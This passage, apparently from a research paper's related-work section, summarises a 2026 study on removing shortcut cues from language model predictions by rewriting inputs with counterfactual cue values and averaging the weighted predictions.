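The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it can't correct free text, but it works without a known cue. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) start from a known cue in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They have a second model rewrite each input with different values of the cue, then take a weighted average of the predictions. They prove that the best predictor unaffected by the shortcut has this form, but that its weights depend on the training distribution. In general, those weights can't be determined from the trained model and unlabelled test data alone. Their practical version chooses among several weightings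 and comes close to the performance of models fine-tuned on balanced data.
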